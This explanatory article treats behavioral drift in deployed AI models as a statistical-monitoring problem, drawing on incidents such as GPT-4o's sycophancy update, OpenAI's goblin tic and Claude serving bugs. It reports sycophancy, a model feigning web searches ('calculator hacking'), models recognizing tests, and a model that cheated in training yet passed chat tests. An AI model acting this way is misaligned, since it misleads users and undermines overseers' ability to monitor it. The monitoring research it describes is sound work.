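# Behavioral drift in deployed AI models as a signal separate from rule violations

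## What behavioral drift is and how it differs from breaking a rule

Behavioral drift is a lasting change from how a deployed AI model normally behaves. It can happen overnight or build up over months, and it can be an improvement. Identifying drift requires a behavioral baseline, which is a measured record of how the model normally behaves and how much that behavior varies. A rule violation, by contrast, is an output or action that breaks a written policy or specification, whether or not anyone detects it. A checker can identify a violation by comparing the output with the rule, without knowing the model's history.

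A model can drift without breaking any rule, and its operator then has to decide whether the change alone is reason to act. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats running a language model as a problem of statistical process control, the branch of statistics used to monitor production lines. Under this approach, the operator asks whether the system's behavior has changed rather than whether a particular answer is good. Manufacturers have worked on detecting change for a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

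### What can change a deployed model

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, counts a model as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". A chatbot or coding assistant is built around a large language model, a program that produces text from billions of learned numbers called weights. Users never interact with the weights alone. The developer puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before every conversation. Serving software controls how long the model may reason and how much of the conversation it receives. Tools let it search the web or run code, and a memory feature carries facts from one conversation to the next. People usually call this whole assembly "the model", and it is what a monitor observes.

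Any of these parts can change while the product keeps its name. Willison (2025) notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch. Behavior can also change when the weights do not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding assistant to a new default setting, a caching bug and an added system-prompt instruction. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory, too, had in some cases worsened sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users.

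An assistant's users can also change. If a tutoring assistant suddenly attracts nurses, its case mix (the composition of the requests it receives) changes, and the record of what it does will change too, even if it still answers any given request exactly as before. Whether to call that drift depends on how the baseline treats the requests, and this is one of the harder problems in building a baseline.

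A model's behavior varies even when no part of it changes. Rao and colleagues stress that the same request can produce different answers on two tries. Users also ask for different things on Monday than on Sunday. So we can't treat a difference between this week and last week as evidence of drift until we know how large ordinary differences are.

### Ordinary scatter and findable causes

Walter Shewhart, who worked on telephone equipment at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s, had the same difficulty with manufactured parts. His *Quality Control Charts* (1926) starts with a manufacturer who realizes that no amount of care will make all units identical. The manufacturer therefore accepts a product that varies from one period to another by no more than chance causes can explain. Statisticians now call this variation in a stable process common-cause variation. Special-cause variation has an identifiable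 cause, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. A process that shows only common-cause variation is called "in control", though it can still consistently produce defective parts.

A school project illustrates the distinction. The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes how eleven-year-old Patrick Nolan recorded when his school bus arrived each morning for about five weeks. The average was about 8:19, and on most mornings the bus came between 8:15 and 8:22. Twice it came at about 8:28. Patrick noted that the door opener was broken on one of those mornings and that there was a new driver on the other. Control limits, which statisticians compute from a process's own past variation, fall at roughly 8:10 and 8:27 for the bus, so only those two mornings lie outside them. Traffic, weather and slow boarding at earlier stops account for the rest of the variation, and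 an investigation into why Tuesday's bus was three minutes later than Monday's would have found nothing worth fixing.

Such an inquiry can also do harm. According to the chapter, overreacting to common causes may make things worse, and this applies to AI too. An engineer who edits the system prompt after every bad day adds a new source of variation to a process that had no such source to remove.

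Specification limits, the other kind of bound, are set by someone who knows what the customer needs. They mark what is acceptable, regardless of what the process usually does. According to the textbook, the two kinds of limit are unrelated, and specification limits should never be drawn on a control chart. In the bus example, if the school had required only a pickup before 8:30, every morning would have complied, including the two with a special cause. If the timetable had set the pickup at 8:10, every morning would have broken it, and the control limits would still have singled out the same two.

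### Four combinations

"Has it changed?" and "Is it acceptable?" are thus separate questions, and a process can give any pair of answers. American Laboratory's *Statistics in the Laboratory*, a column in which the chemist Stanley Deming adapts a scheme by the statistician Donald Wheeler, sets them out as two independent axes. For an AI model the combinations look like this:

| | Complies with the rules | Breaks the rules |
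|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Ordinary operation | A steady fault: the model gives a wrong drug dose in 2% of answers, month after month |
| **Changed** | The model refuses more requests than it used to, and the policy allows each refusal | The model starts giving wrong doses that it did not give before |

A drift monitor can't detect a rule violation that was already present in the baseline and hasn't changed since. Only a comparison with the rules can. When a model's behavior has changed and it has also begun to break rules, either check can detect a problem. The disputed case is a model whose behavior has changed but still complies with the rules.

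Deming's column calls this state "the brink of chaos". In its account, engineers can see that something is wrong, but managers do nothing because the product still meets its specification, and the process will probably go out of specification soon. *Two Definitions of Trouble* (Wheeler, 2009) says that a manufacturer whose only measure of trouble is the share of defective items ends up swinging between "benign neglect" and "intense panic".

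This applies to AI models less than the column's tone would suggest. In a factory, the control limits and the specification limits usually concern the same quantity, so a shaft diameter that drifts will eventually exceed its tolerance. A model's behavior often has no specification limit. The models in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) mentioned goblins more and more often, and they could have continued indefinitely without getting any closer to a violation. Developers also change their models on purpose, and a successful upgrade is a special cause too. In a model, then, drift shows only that something findable has changed and that the people responsible may not know what it is.

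### What "no rule was broken" can hide

An operator who looks at a changed model and reports that it broke no rule may be describing any of three situations.

Sometimes no rule covers the behavior, either because nobody thought of it or because one instance of it does no harm. Examples include goblin metaphors and gradual changes in answer length or in how readily the model asks a question back.

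In other cases, a rule exists but nothing tests whether the model follows it. An update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that honesty was already a principle in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy.

A test can also be too noisy to show the breach. Suppose a rule allows wrong doses in at most 1% of answers, and the operator checks it with 100 test questions, accepting one failure. If the true error rate has doubled to 2%, the model will still pass about 40% of the time. Informal evidence is noisy too. Anthropic found early complaints about its coding assistant hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

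A model can violate a rule without anyone detecting it, so drift is strictly free of violations only when no rule covers the behavior. If a rule is untested or its test is noisy, the model may well have broken the rule and only appear compliant to the operator. An uncovered behavior calls for a judgment about whether it matters, and perhaps for a new rule, while an untested rule needs a test and a noisy test needs more questions. When an alarm goes off, the operator usually cannot tell which situation applies. This uncertainty is a reason to investigate drift, since some changes that seem to comply will turn out to be violations that the tests missed.

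### An assistant that refuses more often

Suppose an assistant refuses 4% of the requests it gets. Its policy lets it decline requests for medical or legal advice when the risk seems too high, and gives it some discretion over how much risk is too high. Its operator samples 2,000 requests a day and counts the refusals. The sample usually contains about 80, and random variation alone would leave nearly every day's count between 55 and 105. Then the rate rises to 6%, or about 120 refusals in each day's sample.

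A reviewer now checks all 120 refusals against the policy. The assistant was free to decline each of these requests, so every refusal passes. The 1,880 answers pass too. The day's violation count is zero, the same as when the refusal rate was 4%.

Checking each conversation more carefully would not have revealed the change, because a check on a single output can only result in a pass or a fail, and the change was in the proportion of refusals across many conversations. Nobody could identify which 40 of the 120 refusals were extra, because any of them might have occurred on an ordinary day. The change becomes visible only when someone counts the refusals and compares the total with the baseline. Prins, in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, describes statistical process control as the same kind of comparison, between what is happening today and what happened previously.

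The change may matter a good deal. On a service that handles a million requests a day, a rise of two percentage points means 20,000 more refusals daily. The change may also be harmless if riskier requests have started to come in, or even welcome if the assistant used to be too lax, and the refusal count alone doesn't show which.

Rules about rates would not remove the need for a separate notion of drift. An operator could sensibly cap refusals at, say, 5%, which would make a rise to 6% an ordinary violation. But the cap would miss a fall from 4% to 1%, which could be the more dangerous change. The operator also has to choose the number, and often the only available guide is the baseline, meaning what the model normally does. Finally, someone has to think of the quantity beforehand, and it is hard to imagine a developer writing a limit on mentions of goblins.

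### The question

An intervention is anything someone does because of an alarm, from opening an investigation to rolling a model back to an earlier version. Xie mentions recalibration, auditing, human review, falling back on another system and suspending a single feature. The question is whether a departure from baseline, with no known violation, should by itself prompt an intervention, and if so which one. The answer may depend on the intervention, because asking an engineer to review the refusal logs for an hour takes much less justification than withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

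Practitioners have not agreed on how drift differs from breaking a rule. Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Compliance monitoring checks a system against laws, standards and guidelines, while functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues "to work as intended". The second definition combines two standards, the system's baseline ("continues") and its specification ("intended"). Workshop participants wondered whether anyone had established baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

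Any such threshold can fail in two ways. It can trigger a false alarm when the monitored behavior has not changed, or it can trigger an alarm late. The time between a real change and the alarm is called the detection delay. With the same data and statistic, an operator can shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch the rise in refusals on its first day will also trigger alarms on some days when the assistant's behavior has not changed.

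## Incidents in which behavior changed and the checks stayed quiet

In four incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, people noticed that a deployed model had changed while the developer's own tests still looked normal. OpenAI and Anthropic later published accounts of the incidents, but neither released the daily figures needed to tell whether a baseline chart (a measured behavior plotted over time, with control limits) would have signaled sooner. Everything below about what such a chart would have done is therefore inference.

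### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had already gone through a long review, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Staff ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, on math, coding, chat and personality. Experienced testers also talked to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could have blocked the launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

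The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the test results over these impressions and launched the model.

OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the first rollout to the end of the rollback.

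The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In this kind of training, the developer scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model toward answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test was poorly suited to catch that mistake because it also measured what people liked in the moment.

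OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch when qualitative evidence alone points to behavior problems, even if the A/B test results are good. It did not say how strong that evidence has to be.

The Model Spec's guidance against sycophancy was thus an untested rule. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. A chart of how often the model endorsed false claims or bad plans on a fixed set of probes (test questions put to it repeatedly) would plausibly have signaled the change before launch. The change was large enough for the public to notice within days, so a small set of probes might have been enough. A chart of thumbs-up ratings might also have signaled a change, but it would have shown a rise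 in approval, and OpenAI treated user approval as a reason to launch. The useful information at launch is which behaviors have changed and whether anyone intended the changes.

### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

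No failing evaluation revealed the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI contrasts it with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions, and a second analysis broke them down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

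The Nerdy system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which explained part of this, and the rest came from training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only in Nerdy training, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers contained the tic, developers reused model-written answers as training examples, and the model became still more likely to produce it.

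OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions. The investigation also gave its researchers new tools for auditing model behavior.

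No rule covered goblins, so this is the clearest of the four cases of drift without a violation, and also the one in which detection mattered least. The November count was already a comparison with a baseline, and it showed that the word had become 2.75 times as common. A chart could have shown the increase somewhat earlier, but only if someone had thought to chart "goblin". A program could instead track every common word, but it would raise many false alarms. Even among the creature words that OpenAI checked, most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

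The delay came after the change was detected, because it seemed too trivial to pursue. If OpenAI had investigated in November why the count had risen, it might have found the reward signal before that signal influenced another model, although OpenAI does not report whether the mentions were already concentrated in Nerdy responses then. The goblin mentions did little harm, but the misdirected reward behind them could as easily have favored something worse, which is a reason to spend a few hours investigating a harmless drift that nobody can explain.

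### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a period of worse answers from Claude to three bugs in the systems that serve it. Anthropic had not meant to change its models' behavior.

The first, on August 5, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. A routine change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted.

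The second bug, from August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The third appeared at about the same time. A model writes by ranking possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and choosing among the most likely, but a shortcut in the ranking sometimes dropped the top one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

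Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not pick up the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final answer can miss it. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which something had gone wrong. The first complaints came in early August, and Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. It started investigating only late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected the increase with the traffic change made the same day.

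Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, thirty days after the first bug appeared, and finished rolling out the remaining fixes by September 18. In its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of the systems customers use, and better tools for following up on complaints.

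Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and requires strict equivalence between them, so that users get the same quality from each. Its tests were too insensitive to show that this requirement had been breached, so this is mostly a case of a noisy test. The routing error is also partly a case of an untested rule, because evaluations were not running continuously on the live systems where it occurred.

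Whether a chart would have helped depends heavily on what it measured. If a misrouted request fails 20 percentage points more often than a correctly routed one, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate by 0.16 points, which is too small to see on any practical quality chart. Misrouting 16% raises it by 3.2 points, but detecting that on a test the model passes about half the time would take roughly a thousand questions within the hour. Stray Thai characters are much easier to detect. Their normal rate in answers to English questions must be close to zero, so even a small increase would probably stand out on the first day. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

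Complaints were another usable measure. A chart of negative reports would plausibly have shown a problem by August 29. If the chart had also marked each infrastructure change, the traffic change would have been the obvious likely cause.

Some of these problems called for ordinary software testing rather than a behavioral baseline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who pointed to an "apparent absence of unit tests". Unit tests are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code, and a test of the ranking step has a correct answer that does not depend on the model's past behavior. But the ranking bug would also have been awkward to catch with a unit test, because it came and went with unrelated conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

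### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic intended each of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints as an improvement. On March 4, 2026, it lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer.

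In internal tests, medium effort had performed slightly worse but run much faster, and Anthropic accepted the tradeoff. Human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the clearing bug. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which also made it harder to reproduce. Several weeks of testing the new instruction showed no drop in scores. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only during the later investigation, when it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations.

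Users noticed the problems first, and Anthropic was investigating their reports from early March, but its evaluations and its own use of the product did not initially reproduce them. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes weeks in which the company seemed to imply that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the accusation that it lacked transparency. It restored high effort on April 7, fixed the clearing bug on April 10 and withdrew the instruction on April 20, so the three changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days.

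Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers get. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and to put any change that might reduce the model's intelligence through a trial period before releasing it gradually.

The three changes belong to different categories, though users saw them as one long decline. No rule covered how hard the assistant should think by default. The clearing bug violated Anthropic's design, which called for a single clearing, and the tests did not expose the fault in resumed sessions. The damage from the instruction was small, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect it.

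The most useful chart would also have differed for each change. Reasoning per request must have fallen when the default changed, but a chart of it would only have confirmed a change Anthropic had made on purpose. A chart would have been more useful for the clearing bug, which forced the system to reprocess stored text it would normally have reused. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. A chart of reprocessing in resumed sessions would plausibly have shown the problem within days of March 26. The instruction would have shortened the model's messages as intended, and only a large test of coding quality could have shown the decline in quality.

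### Two outside records of Claude Code

Measurements by outsiders give some evidence of what charts would have shown for Claude Code. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and records how many it completes. MarginLab, which is independent of the AI developers, built the tracker in response to the 2025 bugs. On April 6, while medium effort and the clearing bug were both still in place, StanAngeloff wrote in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker showed "Nominal".

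The tracker's sample size helps explain why. With 50 tasks, the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. That threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks, and to 2.3 points with 1,400 tasks, about a month's worth. If the April 16 instruction had lowered this pass rate by 3 points, the tracker would have needed weeks to show it, but Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The clearing bug may never have occurred in the tracker, since a benchmark task doesn't normally sit idle for an hour.

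The other record comes from a user's own logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. In the two weeks up to February 12, the assistant read files 6.6 times for every edit. The ratio then fell to 2.8, and after March 8 to 2.0. By then, a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read, up from 6% at the start.

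The drop has problems as an example of the kind of change a baseline chart should find. The ratio fell in mid-February, nearly three weeks before the first change that Anthropic later named. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to a deliberate change on February 9, the release of a new model that sets its own thinking time. Anyone investigating an alarm in February would probably have traced it to that upgrade. The case mix also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Claude wrote the analysis, and Cherny disputes part of it. He says one change that the analysis links to the decline only hid the model's reasoning and did not reduce it.

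The baseline is also very short. The ratio was 21.8, 6.3 and 5.2 in the first three calendar weeks. The lower control limit calculated in the usual way from those values would be below zero, so no fall in the ratio could have crossed it. The first week had only three days of data, and excluding it would reduce the baseline to two values.

Even so, a measure of how the assistant worked changed a lot in these logs, while the tracker's measure of whether it succeeded triggered no alarm. Both measures can be right, because an assistant can skip most of its background reading and still solve a self-contained benchmark task. The size of the decline also depended on the measure. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec found a 47% drop in Claude's code quality by its own count of defects, security issues and completed tasks. Anthropic found a 3% drop for its prompt instruction.

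### What published incidents leave out

These four incidents show that a model can change enough to justify a rollback while its developer's tests look fine. We can't infer from them how often a departure from baseline matters, because companies write public accounts of the changes that upset people, and nobody publishes a list of the ones that didn't matter. All five major updates to GPT-4o concerned its personality and helpfulness, so each presumably moved some behavioral measure, but OpenAI's account describes trouble with only one. Harmful changes that nobody noticed are also missing from the record.

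User complaints are an unreliable substitute for measurement. In 2024 many people were convinced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic investigated, found no widespread issue and said it had changed neither the model nor the software that runs it. The complaints may well have been a false alarm. But in 2026, when complaints turned out to have real causes, Anthropic's evaluations also failed to reproduce the problems at first. A developer's failure to find a problem is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic's 2024 statement that it had changed nothing is stronger evidence.

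Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code's pass rate fell from a baseline of about 65% to about 52%, "past the significance threshold". Brown sells access to competing models and so has an interest in such a finding. A test at the usual 5% level, applied every day for 95 days, would flag about five days even if nothing had changed. A week of low scores is harder to dismiss than one bad day, but because the cause is unknown, it is impossible to tell whether this was another incident or an unlucky run.

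Hindsight also makes the charts imagined for the four incidents look more useful than they should, because each tracks a measure chosen by someone who already knows what went wrong. OpenAI could have chosen sycophancy in advance, because its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Anyone who had seen text-generation software fail could reasonably have guessed stray foreign characters. It is much less likely that anyone would have thought to count file reads per edit or mentions of goblins.

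## Turning behavior into a number that can be tracked

A control chart needs a number for each day or week, but a language model produces text. To turn text into a number, the operator chooses a behavior, collects answers in which it could appear, scores each answer, and summarizes the scores. For the assistant that refused more often, the operator sampled 2,000 requests a day, marked whether the assistant declined each one, and calculated the daily percentage declined. Xie proposes reducing conversations to a series of scores in this way so that a sequential test can check for a change as each new score arrives.

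Any step in the measurement can change the number even when the model has not changed. For example, the questions might be harder or the scorer might be a new version. The operator therefore has to keep as many steps fixed as possible and find out how much the others vary.

### How much an unchanged model varies

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Identical prompts can produce different answers even at temperature 0, where the model should always take its top-ranked word. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was 24% of the number of runs, or about seven different texts in 30 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, running locally, it was 9%. Slightly rewording the prompts raised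 these figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

Nicholson's measure counts any difference in wording, even between two answers that give the same advice. Sorting answers into categories removes much of this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they repeated their questions to an unchanged version of each model, one model's answers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the other's 7.0%, which is low enough for this method to be usable.

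### Fixed questions or real conversations

The answers can come from probes or from a sample of real traffic. Probes keep the questions the same, so a difference between two weeks can't come from a change in what users ask. They can also test behavior that rarely comes up in real traffic, such as how a model responds when its operator wants to shut it down. But a few hundred questions cover little of what people ask, and a probe sent straight to the model may bypass the system prompt, memory and routing that users get. Few probe sets would imitate the idle sessions that triggered Claude Code's clearing bug.

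Real traffic includes such conditions, but it changes with the users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI provide some evidence of how much this matters in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model write the next reply. When GPT-5.4 answered conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and then from its own, its measured rate of a given misbehavior differed by a factor of up to about 2.5, though only the conversations had changed.

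Misbehavior rates in live traffic changed even while a single model was in service. For the median category, these changes were larger than those from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so users were not the only cause. Statistically adjusting for case mix can remove some of the users' contribution if the operator has recorded the relevant differences.

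Traffic is useful because there is so much of it. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model, which is more than most probe sets provide. Some behaviors are much rarer, such as "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 turns. A developer with millions of conversations can track such a rate, but a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

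Developers don't see all of their traffic either. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business customers, programmers using the API and any conversation with an attached file. A change confined to the excluded conversations would not have appeared in their figures.

### Models that recognize tests

Another weakness of probes is that models can usually tell them from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model's written reasoning mentioned obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py.

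*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the same ability in 12 models. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The study asked the models directly, so its results show that models can recognize tests but not that they act on that recognition unprompted.

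If a model recognizes probes and behaves a little better on them than with users, the difference cancels in week-to-week comparisons as long as it stays constant. But the comparison can miss drift if an update changes how the model treats users and not how it answers obvious tests. Kaplan cites a similar case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose model had learned to cheat during training and become misaligned more broadly. Extra safety training on chat-style prompts made it look fine in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A newer model might also answer the old probes differently because it recognizes more of them, which would show up on the chart as drift.

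Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replayed transcripts as tests, close to the rate for real traffic. Williams and colleagues developed replay to forecast, before release, how a new model will behave, but an operator could also keep one sample of conversations and replay it every week. That would hold the questions constant without making them look like a test, at least until the sample no longer resembled what users ask.

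Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the subset of these categories that OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, replay forecast the rates no better overall than assuming no change, partly because many rates barely moved. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, which it predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 turns when the actual rate was 35. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. A weekly replay would have the same limitation, and one that ran on separate servers would have missed Anthropic's routing error of August 2025.

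### Calibrating a set of probes

Wherever the answers come from, the operator needs to know the smallest change the measurement can detect. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, borrowed the procedure for this from laboratory scales, which are tested by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight.

Kaplan's probes start from "stems", each a question designed to reveal one tendency. Six paraphrases of a stem make six probes, so that a result doesn't depend on a single wording. Thirty stems test self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contains 35 plainly harmful requests, without paraphrases. A separate language model sorts each reply into a category, and the summary number is the share of replies in the category Kaplan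 designated as aligned. Hedged replies count as not aligned.

The null test is like weighing an object twice. Kaplan ran every probe twice on each version of a model and compared the two sets of answers. Nothing had changed between the runs, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 versions and settings, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 percentage points, with an average difference of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance alone.

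A null test run in one session may understate the variation an operator would see over months. When Kaplan measured the same unmodified model on different server instances, the readings varied by up to about 3 points. Much of this variation disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies based on a misreading of the question, so it may have come partly from the scoring.

Kaplan also found that the scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it reread the same replies. Most of the remaining variability came from randomness in the models' answers. An operator who wants more precision should therefore add questions before improving the scorer. The added questions have to be new, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. In the worst case, this agreement tripled the variance of a comparison, so 360 replies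 carried about as much information as 120 independent ones.

The scorer doesn't have to be smarter than the model it scores, because Kaplan's method compares two readings by the same scorer, so any constant bias cancels. However, the method misses any change the scorer can't detect at all, and the bias may not cancel if someone replaces the scorer between readings.

### The smallest drift a measurement can detect

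Kaplan summarizes precision as the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting. A difference counts as detected if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The minimum detectable drift is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% limit, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many stems.

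For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, the smallest detectable change on self-interest was about 3 points with reasoning on and 6.5 to 8 points with it off. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, it was 8 to 11 points. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points because there were only 35 questions.

The differences on self-interest come mostly from how often each model gives the aligned answer to begin with. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of the aligned answer. Qwen with reasoning on gives that answer about 95% of the time, so its variance is 0.05. Llama gives it about 63% of the time, so its variance is 0.23, nearly five times as large. A model near the top of the scale is therefore easier to measure, but it has so little room to improve that the probes can hardly detect improvement.

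These figures also affect how to interpret a result of "no drift". If the smallest detectable drift is 11 points, a drift of 5 points could easily be present when the comparison shows nothing. Kaplan reports each null result with an upper bound on the drift that could have gone undetected, and an operator could do the same for every week in which a chart shows no drift.

### Known doses of drift

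To test the instrument on real changes, Kaplan produced them by fine-tuning both models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 medical questions and answers, and Kaplan varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful from none to all. Kaplan then compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

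An operator watching a deployed model usually has no such twin and can compare the model only with its earlier self. That baseline would have changed the result here, because training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory, but they agree with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. To an operator, this would be drift that nobody would find by searching the training data for harmful examples.

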